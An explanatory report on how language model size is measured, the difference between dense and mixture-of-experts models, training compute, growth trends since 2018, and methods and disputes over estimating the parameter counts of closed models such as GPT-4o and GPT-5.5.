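# The growth of language model size, and what a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would require

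## What does a parameter count measure, and what makes a model dense?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers usually state its size as a parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compiled the sizes of 238 notable machine-learning systems and found that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1950 and 2018, then by another five between 2018 and 2022. Several forecasters extended the curve and expected models with 100 trillion parameters within a few years. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, has 175 billion, about 570 times fewer.

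The cost of a model with 100 trillion parameters depends heavily on how many of them it uses for each word of text. Two models with the same parameter count can differ a thousandfold or more in the arithmetic they perform per word. The forecasts are hard to assess without this distinction. This report is mainly concerned with *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every word.

### Parameters and tokens

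A parameter, also called a weight, is one of the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Most parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and most of the network's computation consists of multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by these matrices. During training, a program runs text through the network, measures the error of the predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights stay fixed after training stops. The parameter count excludes choices that engineers make by hand, such as the number of layers, and temporary values that the network computes while it runs.

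Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar ratio for a collection of web text, in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. The vocabulary, which is the list of all distinct tokens, had 50,257 entries.

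### Where the parameters sit

GPT-3 and the large language models that followed it are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers with nearly identical structure. Each token passes through the stack as a vector, whose length is the model's width. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288.

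To process a token, a language model first uses the parameters in its embedding table, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The token's row becomes its starting vector. Each layer then performs two operations on that vector.

Attention combines information from different positions in the text. Three matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may draw on, converts the match scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix maps the result back into the main vector. In the standard design each matrix has width × width entries, so attention has 4 × width² parameters per layer.

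The feed-forward part handles each position separately. One matrix expands the vector to four times its length, a simple function sets the negative entries to zero (or does something similar), and another matrix shrinks the vector back to its original length. Each matrix has 4 × width² parameters, so the two have 8 × width² in total.

Adding attention and feed-forward, and multiplying by the number of layers, gives the approximation that Kaplan and colleagues use:

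N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-3 this is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. The formula omits the embedding table. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenization, so it has one row for each of the 50,257 entries mentioned above, plus one for each of the 2,048 positions in its input window. Those 52,305 rows of 12,288 parameters add 0.64 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion, which is usually rounded to 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also gives 174.6 billion in its appendix on training compute.

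Conventions differ on whether a parameter count includes embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out because doing so makes the relation between size and performance cleaner. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The choice changes the total by less than half a percent for the full-size GPT-3. In the smallest model of the GPT-3 family, with 12 layers and a width of 768, embeddings make up 40 million of 125 million parameters, nearly a third.

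Newer transformers depart from the standard proportions, but the formula still gives a close estimate of their parameter counts. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has three feed-forward matrices per layer where GPT-3 has two, and narrower attention matrices. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, attributes 56 billion of the model's 70 billion parameters to the feed-forward layers, 12 billion to attention and 2 billion to the vocabulary matrices. For the model's 80 layers and width of 8,192, the formula gives 64 billion, about 6 percent below the actual count excluding the vocabulary matrices.

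### Dense networks, mixtures of experts and lookup tables

The computation needed to run a network is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s means operations per second.) When a network multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, it multiplies each weight by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum. Running the network therefore takes 2 FLOP per token for each weight it uses, and none for the weights it skips.

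In a dense model, every token passes through every matrix. GPT-3 is dense and uses about 2 × 175 billion = 350 billion FLOP on each token. The embedding table is an exception, because GPT-3 reads only a few of its rows as a token enters, but the table is such a small part of the model that GPT-3 still counts as dense.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. A small additional network, the router or gate, picks the experts for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) set the pattern with a mixture-of-experts layer that had up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful ran for any example. In transformers, the experts usually replace the feed-forward part of a layer, and attention stays dense. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, describes such systems as several smaller specialised models stitched together,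 with each query going to the most suitable one. This description conveys the saving in computation but is a little misleading about the mechanism, because the router picks experts separately for each token in every layer that has them, and all the experts in a model share the same attention matrices.

Mixture-of-experts models need two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter in the model, and the active count includes only those used for one token. In a dense model, the two counts are equal.

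Embedding tables separate size from computation much further. The extreme cases are recommender systems, which make predictions such as whether a user will click on an advertisement. They store a row of numbers for every user, product or other category, and feed the few rows relevant to each prediction into a modest neural network. In one standard benchmark model, the tables take up about 100 gigabytes, ten thousand times as much as the 10 megabytes for all other parameters, according to *The trade-offs of model size in large recommendation models* (2022). *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that Baidu's advertising tables reach 10 terabytes. Reading a row from a table requires almost no arithmetic. The lookup is mathematically the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a single one and zeros everywhere else, but the computer can skip all the multiplications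 by zero, as *InTune* (2023) explains.

A toy case makes the difference concrete. Take a budget of one million parameters and spend it in each of these ways, ignoring the small cost of the router:

| Design | Total parameters | Used for one token | FLOP for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense matrix, 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Ten experts of 100,000 weights, one chosen | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
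| Lookup table, 10,000 rows of 100 numbers | 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0 |

All of them are "million-parameter models", so a reader could not tell them apart from the total alone. Villalobos and colleagues encountered this problem in their own data. They set aside one version of Word2Vec, a set of word embeddings with around 10 billion parameters that they date to 2014, because it has so little in common with the other systems in their collection.

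At around 100 trillion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model can need much less computation than a dense one, but about as much memory. Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, worked out a design of each kind on paper. Their dense model has 134 layers, a width of 244,224 and 96 trillion parameters (the formula above gives 95.9 trillion). Their mixture-of-experts model has a similar total, but each feed-forward layer has eight experts and uses only two at a time, so only 28.4 trillion parameters are active. They calculate that a forward pass through one layer would take 133 milliseconds in the dense model and 45 in the mixture of experts. The mixture of experts also has fewer layers, 118, so a pass through all of them would take 5.3 seconds instead of 17.8. The ratio of these times is 0.30, about the same as the ratio of active parameters.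 Both models would need about 385 terabytes of memory during training, because the machines must hold every expert whether or not a given token uses it.

### From parameters to training compute

Training costs more per token than running the finished model, because the network must also work out how to change each weight. The standard estimate of training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations for a single weight, as Farhadi and Pratt (2026) do in a University of Washington lecture. Call the weight w, and suppose it multiplies an incoming number h.

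In the forward pass, the network computes w × h and adds the product to a sum. That is 2 FLOP.

The backward pass works from the error at the end of the network back towards the start. When it reaches w, it has already calculated g, the rate at which the error changes with the sum that w × h went into. It adds up g × h over all the tokens in the batch to find the direction in which to change w. It also adds up g × w over all the sums that h contributed to, which gives the effect of h on the error, and uses the result to continue in the layer below. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP.

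The actual change to the weight adds almost nothing, because it happens once per batch, and a GPT-3 batch contained 3.2 million tokens.

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. They calculated 3.14 × 10²³ from the unrounded parameter count. A computer that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,640 days, or ten years, to perform them.

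The rule leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another. That step uses no parameters, but the computation it requires grows with the length of the text. For GPT-3, with a window of 2,048 tokens, it accounts for about 1.4 percent of the forward pass, according to the formula in Kaplan and colleagues. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* calculates that it requires more computation than the matrix multiplications only when the text is longer than eight times the model's width, or around 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. This threshold rises with width, so a very wide model would rarely reach it.

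A more common error is putting the wrong N into the formula. The total parameter count of a mixture of experts overstates its compute, by a factor of more than three in the design by Gherghescu and colleagues. The total can also overstate the compute of a model without experts. T5, a Google model from 2019, uses one half of the model to process the input text and the other to produce the output, so Brown and colleagues count 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

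Since the formula depends equally on N and D, parameter count alone also says little about how much computation went into training a model. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, has 355 million parameters, less than a seventh as many as the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues estimate that the two took nearly the same compute to train, because RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion tokens during training. Lohn concludes that training compute is a better basis than parameter count for comparing models, and he is surely right when it comes to their abilities. Parameter count still matters because it affects how much memory a model needs and how much it costs to run.

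### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length, though people often use the word for any fast growth. A quantity that goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 in successive years grows exponentially, and so does a savings account at 2 percent interest.

The usual way to check is to plot the quantity on a logarithmic axis, where each step upward stands for a multiplication by ten. If a model size s starts at s₀ and gains g orders of magnitude per year, then after t years

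log₁₀ s = log₁₀ s₀ + g × t

which is a straight line with slope g. Growth that is slowing down bends below the line, and growth faster than exponential bends above it. Real models scatter widely around any line, so Villalobos and colleagues add a random term to the equation and estimate the slope statistically.

A doubling is a gain of log₁₀ 2, or 0.301 orders of magnitude, so a slope of g gives a doubling time of 0.301 / g years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.9 for 2018 to 2022 when they treat all models as a single trend. At that rate, sizes grew about eightfold each year and doubled every 0.33 years, or about four months. (They list 4.2 months, from the unrounded slope.) Their slope for the decades before 2018 is 0.1, which gives a doubling time of about three years.

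Growing from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 100 trillion takes a little over nine doublings. At four months per doubling, that growth would take just over three years, which would have put a 100-trillion-parameter model in the middle of 2023. At the earlier rate, it would take more than 27 years.

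## How large have the largest language models been?

The largest dense language model that a developer has described in detail and trained in full is Google's PaLM, from April 2022, which has 540 billion parameters. Several mixture-of-experts models have more parameters in total. The sizes of most leading commercial models are unknown because their developers have published few of them since 2023. Outside estimates of one model's size have differed by a factor of six.

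The table lists models that held a record for size or are often used as reference points. A figure is "disclosed" if the developer published a technical description or the weights, "reported" if it is commonly attributed to the developer but less well documented, and "estimated" if someone outside the developer inferred it.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Dense? | Status |
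|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | all | yes | disclosed |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | about half | yes | disclosed |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
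| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | one expert in 2,048 per expert layer | no | disclosed |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | probably not | estimated |
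| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | yes | disclosed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | a fraction | no | disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | no | reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | a fraction | no | reported |

T5 counts as dense, despite its two halves, because it has no router.

### Dense models and total counts

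The size of the largest dense model grew about 4,600-fold in less than four years, from GPT-1 to PaLM. The sizes from this period are reliable because the developers also published the shapes of their networks, so readers can check the parameter counts. For example, MT-NLG has 105 layers and a width of 20,480. The formula from the previous section gives 12 × 105 × 20,480², or 528 billion parameters, and the embedding table adds about a billion more.

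Since then, no dense model has clearly surpassed PaLM in size. Llama 3.1 405B is three quarters as large. The only candidate is Tele-FLM-1T, a trillion-parameter dense model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research institute of China Telecom published in 2024. Its developers enlarged it in stages from a model with 52 billion parameters and trained it only briefly at full size, so it is better seen as an experiment in enlarging networks than as a finished model.

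Total counts passed a trillion much earlier. Eight months after GPT-3, Google's Switch Transformer had nine times as many parameters, because each of its expert layers had 2,048 experts. Later in 2021, Alibaba described M6-10T, an experimental text-and-image model with 10 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, the largest recent model in the table, has well under a third as many parameters as M6-10T and about a thirty-sixth of 100 trillion.

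Mistral Large 4 has almost twice as many parameters in total as PaLM, but it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. That is 9 percent of the number PaLM uses and 28 percent of the number used by GPT-3, the record-holder of 2020, so Mistral Large 4 does less arithmetic per token than either.

Larger models may be on the way. In April 2026 Elon Musk said his company xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, but neither had a confirmed release by early October 2026.

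OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 in its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The other leading companies have mostly withheld their models' sizes too, so most of the firm figures since then come from open models, whose weights anyone can download and count. A list of known sizes therefore covers nearly all the leading models up to 2022 but mainly open ones after that, and a fall in the largest known size doesn't necessarily mean that the largest model shrank.

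### Estimates from serving speed and price

Outsiders can still see how fast a closed model writes and what its developer charges for it. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this information to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models. He was a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, at the time.

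A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch weights from memory and multiply by them, so a smaller model can write faster on the same hardware. Operators usually serve many users together, which produces more tokens each time the weights are fetched but slows down the text each user receives. They can therefore run a given model on a given chip at a range of speeds and prices, where faster text costs more per token. A smaller model allows faster text, lower prices, or some of both.

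Erdil started from GPT-4, which he assumed has 1.8 trillion parameters. In December 2024, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4. Its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second. The newest version of GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second. Each lower price suggests a smaller model, but price alone isn't enough to determine how much smaller.

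Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size using Epoch's internal model of serving costs. He plotted the curves for GPT-4 and for scaled-down copies of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, assuming a cost of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI was comfortably serving GPT-4o at over 100 tokens per second, presumably at a profit. Depending on the size of that profit, the curves suggest a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which Erdil rounds to about 200 billion. He warns that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

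Erdil's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served about 60 tokens per second. Erdil thinks a very well optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that price and speed, but only at break-even. Since he assumes Anthropic charges well above its costs, he infers that Sonnet is considerably smaller than GPT-4. He also takes into account that Sonnet hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens, and settles on around 400 billion parameters.

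Erdil also had separate evidence from open models that the leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B are dense models with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on a quality index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis computes from many tests. If 70 billion parameters were enough to beat GPT-4, OpenAI did not need close to 1.8 trillion to beat it. Erdil's conclusion that the leading models had shrunk is therefore more certain than either of his two estimates.

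Any error in the assumed size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed, carries over to these estimates. If GPT-4 had only 900 billion parameters, the same reasoning would put GPT-4o at about 110 billion. These estimates also depend on profit margins and engineering that outsiders cannot see. For example, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the chips must fetch, which makes the model look smaller than it is.

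Mixtures of experts complicate these estimates further, because their speed and price depend on both total and active parameters. Erdil scales down GPT-4's total and active parameters by the same factor, so his total for GPT-4o is right only if that model activates about the same share of its parameters as GPT-4 does.

Although the leading models were small at the time, Erdil put the chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4 at around 80 percent. Published model sizes are not enough for people outside the companies to check this forecast.

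### Estimates from factual knowledge

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the AI assistant start-up Pine AI, tried to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. He points out that better training can give a small model reasoning skills that used to require a large one, but that a model can't work out the year a particular town was founded by reasoning. It has to store the fact in its parameters. Earlier experiments that Li cites found a capacity of about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, so each founding year uses the capacity of roughly two to five parameters.

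Li gives each model the same 1,400 questions and compares its score with those of models whose size is known. The questions come in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extreme obscurity. The lowest tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth includes the year the town of Eliot in Maine was founded (1810), and the seventh includes the country that Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Because it can only write questions about facts it has stored, Li drew the hard ones from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from publication records of computer scientists. The questions about scientists require a model to name the person's subfield along with one paper, system, institution or co-author.

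Li assigned questions to tiers using six reference models of increasing size. The smallest has half a billion parameters. The fifth, Kimi K2.5, has a trillion, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. For example, a question goes into the fifth tier if Kimi K2.5 answers it correctly and the fourth model does not. The seventh tier is for questions that all six get wrong.

In the first version, which appeared in April 2026, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer cost 1 point. An answer with the right subfield but no supporting detail earned half a point. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across the tiers. He did this for 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to the results:

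score = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. Every tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points to the score. The line accounts for 91.7 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.917).

Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the size at which the line gives the model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent, so log₁₀ N = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99, and N is about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion. With unrounded coefficients, Li got 9.7 trillion, the figure that spread on social media.

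The line relates the score to the logarithm of model size, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated size. One percentage point changes the estimate by 17 percent. Open models' scores typically differ from the line by about 4 points, which corresponds to nearly a factor of two in size. Li's 90 percent range extends a factor of three in either direction, which puts GPT-5.5 between 3.2 and 28.7 trillion parameters.

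Li also tested the line by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and about two thirds of the predictions were within a factor of two. A few were far off. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia was predicted to have about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, was predicted to have about 18 billion.

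### How the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion

Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who go by their first names on the forum LessWrong, reran Li's code and published their findings as *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Two of the problems they found had a large effect on the estimates.

One was a scoring floor. A model gets a negative score in any tier where it gives more wrong answers than correct ones. Li's paper stated that these scores counted in full, but his code replaced them with zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more and admit ignorance less. Without the floor, the average score drops from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models with more than 500 billion.

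Removing the floor therefore makes the line almost twice as steep, so a tenfold increase in size now corresponds to about 28 points instead of 15. This greatly changes the size estimates for the top models. A closed model that scores 15 points more than an open one would be about ten times as large on the original line, but only 3.4 times as large on the steeper line.

The other problem was that Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. For 86 of the 345 computer scientists, they found at least one other researcher with the same name and a fair number of citations. Of the 557 questions from Wikidata, 45 concerned something that shares its name with at least two other entries. For example, the only accepted answer for the country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Some answers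 were debatable even when the name was not ambiguous. Dan Suciu counted as a specialist in programming languages, so a model lost a point for placing him in databases, the field of his most-cited work.

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 to 1.1 trillion. Most of the drop came from removing the floor. In a reply under the post, Li reported that this change alone lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion in a setting without extended reasoning.

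Benjamin and Lawrence say they are quite uncertain how many parameters GPT-5.5 has, and they don't favor the estimate of 1.5 trillion over the estimate of 9.7 trillion. They take the difference between the two estimates as a sign that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the floor was no more arbitrary than the rest of the scoring, and that removing it made the line fit the open models worse. Removing the floor did lower R², from 0.917 to 0.815.

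I do not think a better fit is enough to support the higher number, though, because scoring rules that fit the open models about equally well can give different estimates for the closed ones. Benjamin and Lawrence also tried a milder penalty of a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. It fitted the open models slightly better than Li's original rule, but its estimates for closed models seemed too low to them.

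Li accepted the criticism. He explained that his AI agent and Anthropic's coding tool had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. He then recalculated the estimates under a range of scoring choices. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion, and reached 163 trillion when he used only the Wikidata questions. Gemini's estimates are inflated regardless of the scoring, because it was one of the reference models that defined the tiers. Li concluded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

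### The revised estimate

Li's revised paper drops the penalty, so a wrong answer earns zero, as a refusal does. No tier can have a negative score, so a floor no longer matters. He also cleaned up the questions and fitted the line to 93 open models. GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6 percent, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90 percent range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or about 1.5 to 15 trillion.

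The revised paper also gives results for other scoring rules. Here are some of them for GPT-5.5:

| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Fit to open models (R²) | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.25 | yes | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion |
| −0.25 | no | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion |
| −0.5 | no | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
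| −1 | no | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | no | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

Li prefers the rule without a penalty because it has nothing that someone could adjust to get a desired answer. This is a sensible reason, but it does not make 4.7 trillion more accurate than the estimates near it. All the rules in his comparison with an R² above 0.9 give between 2.2 and 4.9 trillion. The rules that give less than 2 trillion fit the open models clearly worse, which is some reason to think that 1.5 trillion is too low.

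Besides the choice of scoring rule, the estimates are uncertain because Li had very few open models with a trillion parameters or more to fit the line to. The largest was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion assumes that the line stays straight to about three times that size. For models above a trillion parameters, Li advises assuming a wider range of uncertainty than the one he states.

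Refusals distort the estimates too. In one of Li's comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.6 percent. On the revised line, that gap would make 3.7 Sonnet more than 20 times as large as its successor. Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, and 3.7 Sonnet only 15 percent. Li suspects that most of the score gap comes from how Anthropic trained the newer model to respond when unsure. He therefore treats his estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. The revised figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is only 538 billion parameters, but it rises to 1.5 trillion under a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers heavily.

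The same weights can produce different estimates. The first version estimated xAI's Grok 4.20 at 110 billion parameters when it answered directly and 540 billion when it could reason first. Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections narrowed this gap only from a factor of 4.9 to 3.9. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in Li's set, was estimated at about a tenth of its actual size.

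Training data could matter as much as any of this. Li found that models recall a fact more reliably when more documents state it, and that the fame of the person or place predicts recall less well. A model trained on more text about obscure subjects would therefore probably score higher than another model of the same size. In the first version, GPT-5.5 scored 38.5 percent in the sixth tier and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1 percent. Li interprets the gap as a sign that GPT-5.5 has greater capacity, but better data could explain at least some of it.

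### What follows for closed models

Benjamin and Lawrence thoroughly tested the relation between size and knowledge among open models, and it held up. Scores rose by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size for both small and large models, and for both dense models and mixtures of experts. They also confirmed that open models of a given size did not get better at recalling obscure facts between 2023 and April 2026. If they had, a recent closed model might score well because of better training methods rather than greater size. This may change, as one commenter on the post expects developers to stop training models on trivia, which would make the test underestimate the size of newer models.

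The test measures total parameters. Among the mixtures of experts in Li's first version, total size accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores and active size for 51 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that part of this difference arises because those models have similar active counts, mostly between 10 and 40 billion. They still conclude that a mixture of experts with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, recalls facts like a dense model with 600 billion parameters rather than one with 37 billion. So even a perfect estimate of GPT-5.5's size from its score would not show whether the model is dense or how much computation it performs for each token.

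Speed and price could in principle fill this gap, since they depend partly on active parameters. Li suggests combining the two kinds of evidence to narrow the range, but so far they do not agree well. Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, whereas the first version of Li's test put the two at about the same size, 720 and 666 billion parameters. Li's range for GPT-4 just includes 1.8 trillion, but 200 billion is slightly below the range for GPT-4o. Both methods might be partly right if the two models are mixtures of experts with different proportions, or both might be wrong.

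The evidence favours a total of a few trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, but it cannot distinguish 2 trillion from 10 trillion. Smaller differences between rival companies' models mean very little, particularly when one model refuses more often than the other.

GPT-5.5 looks very unlikely to have a total of 100 trillion parameters, which would be 21 times its revised estimate and almost seven times the top of the range. The revised line would give a model of that size an impossible score of 104 percent, so the line must bend before that point. But GPT-5.5 is not close to a perfect score, and even the best models answer no more than about 28 percent of the questions in the top tier. Heavy refusals could in theory make a much larger model look smaller, but its speed would be harder to hide. Erdil estimates that a version of GPT-4 scaled up to about 100 trillion parameters would write only 10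 to 20 tokens per second, several times slower than GPT-4o.

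## Has the growth been exponential?

The growth was exponential only for a while. From GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest dense language model doubled in size about every two months. Over the next two years, the doubling time rose to about 14 months, and the largest size has barely increased since PaLM in April 2022. Training compute has grown much more steadily, by a factor of about five per year since 2020.

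Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant. Whether this is true of language model size depends on which models are counted, because the sizes of the typical well-known model, the largest dense model and the model with the most total parameters have followed different curves.

### Four fits to 238 models

Villalobos and colleagues studied how the size of the typical well-known model grew. They included a machine-learning system if it had more than 1,000 citations, was widely accepted as historically important, improved on the best result in a relevant benchmark, or had an important use, such as in a search engine. They took only the largest model from each paper and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of size against publication date.

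| Period and models | Number of models | Orders of magnitude per year (range) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018, all | 109 | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.1) | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 (0.9 to 1.0) | 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.5) | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 (−0.4 to 0.2) | no trend | 0.00 |

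The doubling time of four months is not a growth rate for language models, because only 71 of the 238 systems are language models. The others recognise images, play games or do something else, and the collection includes recommender systems and mixtures of experts as well as dense networks.

The break in 2018 may partly reflect a shift in the largest experiments from games to language. Growth in training compute had already sped up around 2015, three years before growth in model size did. Some of the largest training runs of those years produced game-playing systems, which have fairly small networks and use most of their compute to simulate games. The move to language could therefore make model size jump without a similar jump in compute. Villalobos and colleagues also note that language models are large for the compute they use.

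For the models above 70 billion parameters, the paper lists a doubling time of 209 months, while Villalobos and colleagues give −14.2 months in their summary on Epoch's website. The slopes behind these figures differ only slightly, at 0 and −0.1 orders of magnitude per year. Doubling time is calculated by dividing by the slope, so when the slope is close to zero, the result is huge and can change sign. The range of slopes in the table allows for anything from a halving every nine months to a doubling every 18 months.

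### What a low R² means

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of model size that the publication date explains. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line and 0 if the date doesn't help predict size. For 2018 to 2022 it is 0.31, so the date leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained. If the publication dates were spread evenly over the four years, an R² of 0.31 and a slope of 0.9 would mean that a typical model was about 30 times larger or smaller than the line predicts.

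Growth could have been exponential despite the low R². Researchers publish both small and large models in any month, and the average logarithm of their sizes could still rise at a steady rate. With enough models, the estimated slope can also be quite precise. But the fitted line is nearly useless for predicting the size of a particular model, and so much scatter can hide a change in the growth rate.

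R² also depends on the length of the period. The fit for 1952 to 2018 has twice the R² of the fit for the following four years, although growth was much slower in the earlier period. Over 66 years, even that slower growth added up to more than six orders of magnitude, which is large compared with the scatter.

### The parameter gap

A single trend line for 2018 to 2022 combines two groups of models. Hardly any models have between 20 and 70 billion parameters, a range that Villalobos and colleagues call the parameter gap. Model size grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude per year below the gap and did not grow measurably above it. The line through all the models rises faster than either group, at 0.9 orders of magnitude per year, because models above the gap appeared only from 2020 onwards and pull up its right-hand end. The four-month doubling time is therefore partly due to the arrival of these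 larger models rather than steady growth within either group.

Villalobos and colleagues tested whether the gap could be due to chance. Assuming a single exponential trend with random scatter, they simulated 238 model sizes at the real publication dates and measured the widest gap with at least ten models on each side. From 10,000 repetitions, they estimated the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. That is too few repetitions to measure such a small probability accurately, but the real gap was clearly far outside the usual range.

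The result is weaker for language models alone, where the probability was 0.02. A gap this wide would be unremarkable among systems in the "other" category, where the probability was 0.23. An Anthropic language model with 52 billion parameters, which did not meet the inclusion criteria, and a smaller version of PaLM with 62 billion also fall within the gap. By 2022 the gap had shrunk from an order of magnitude to about half of one.

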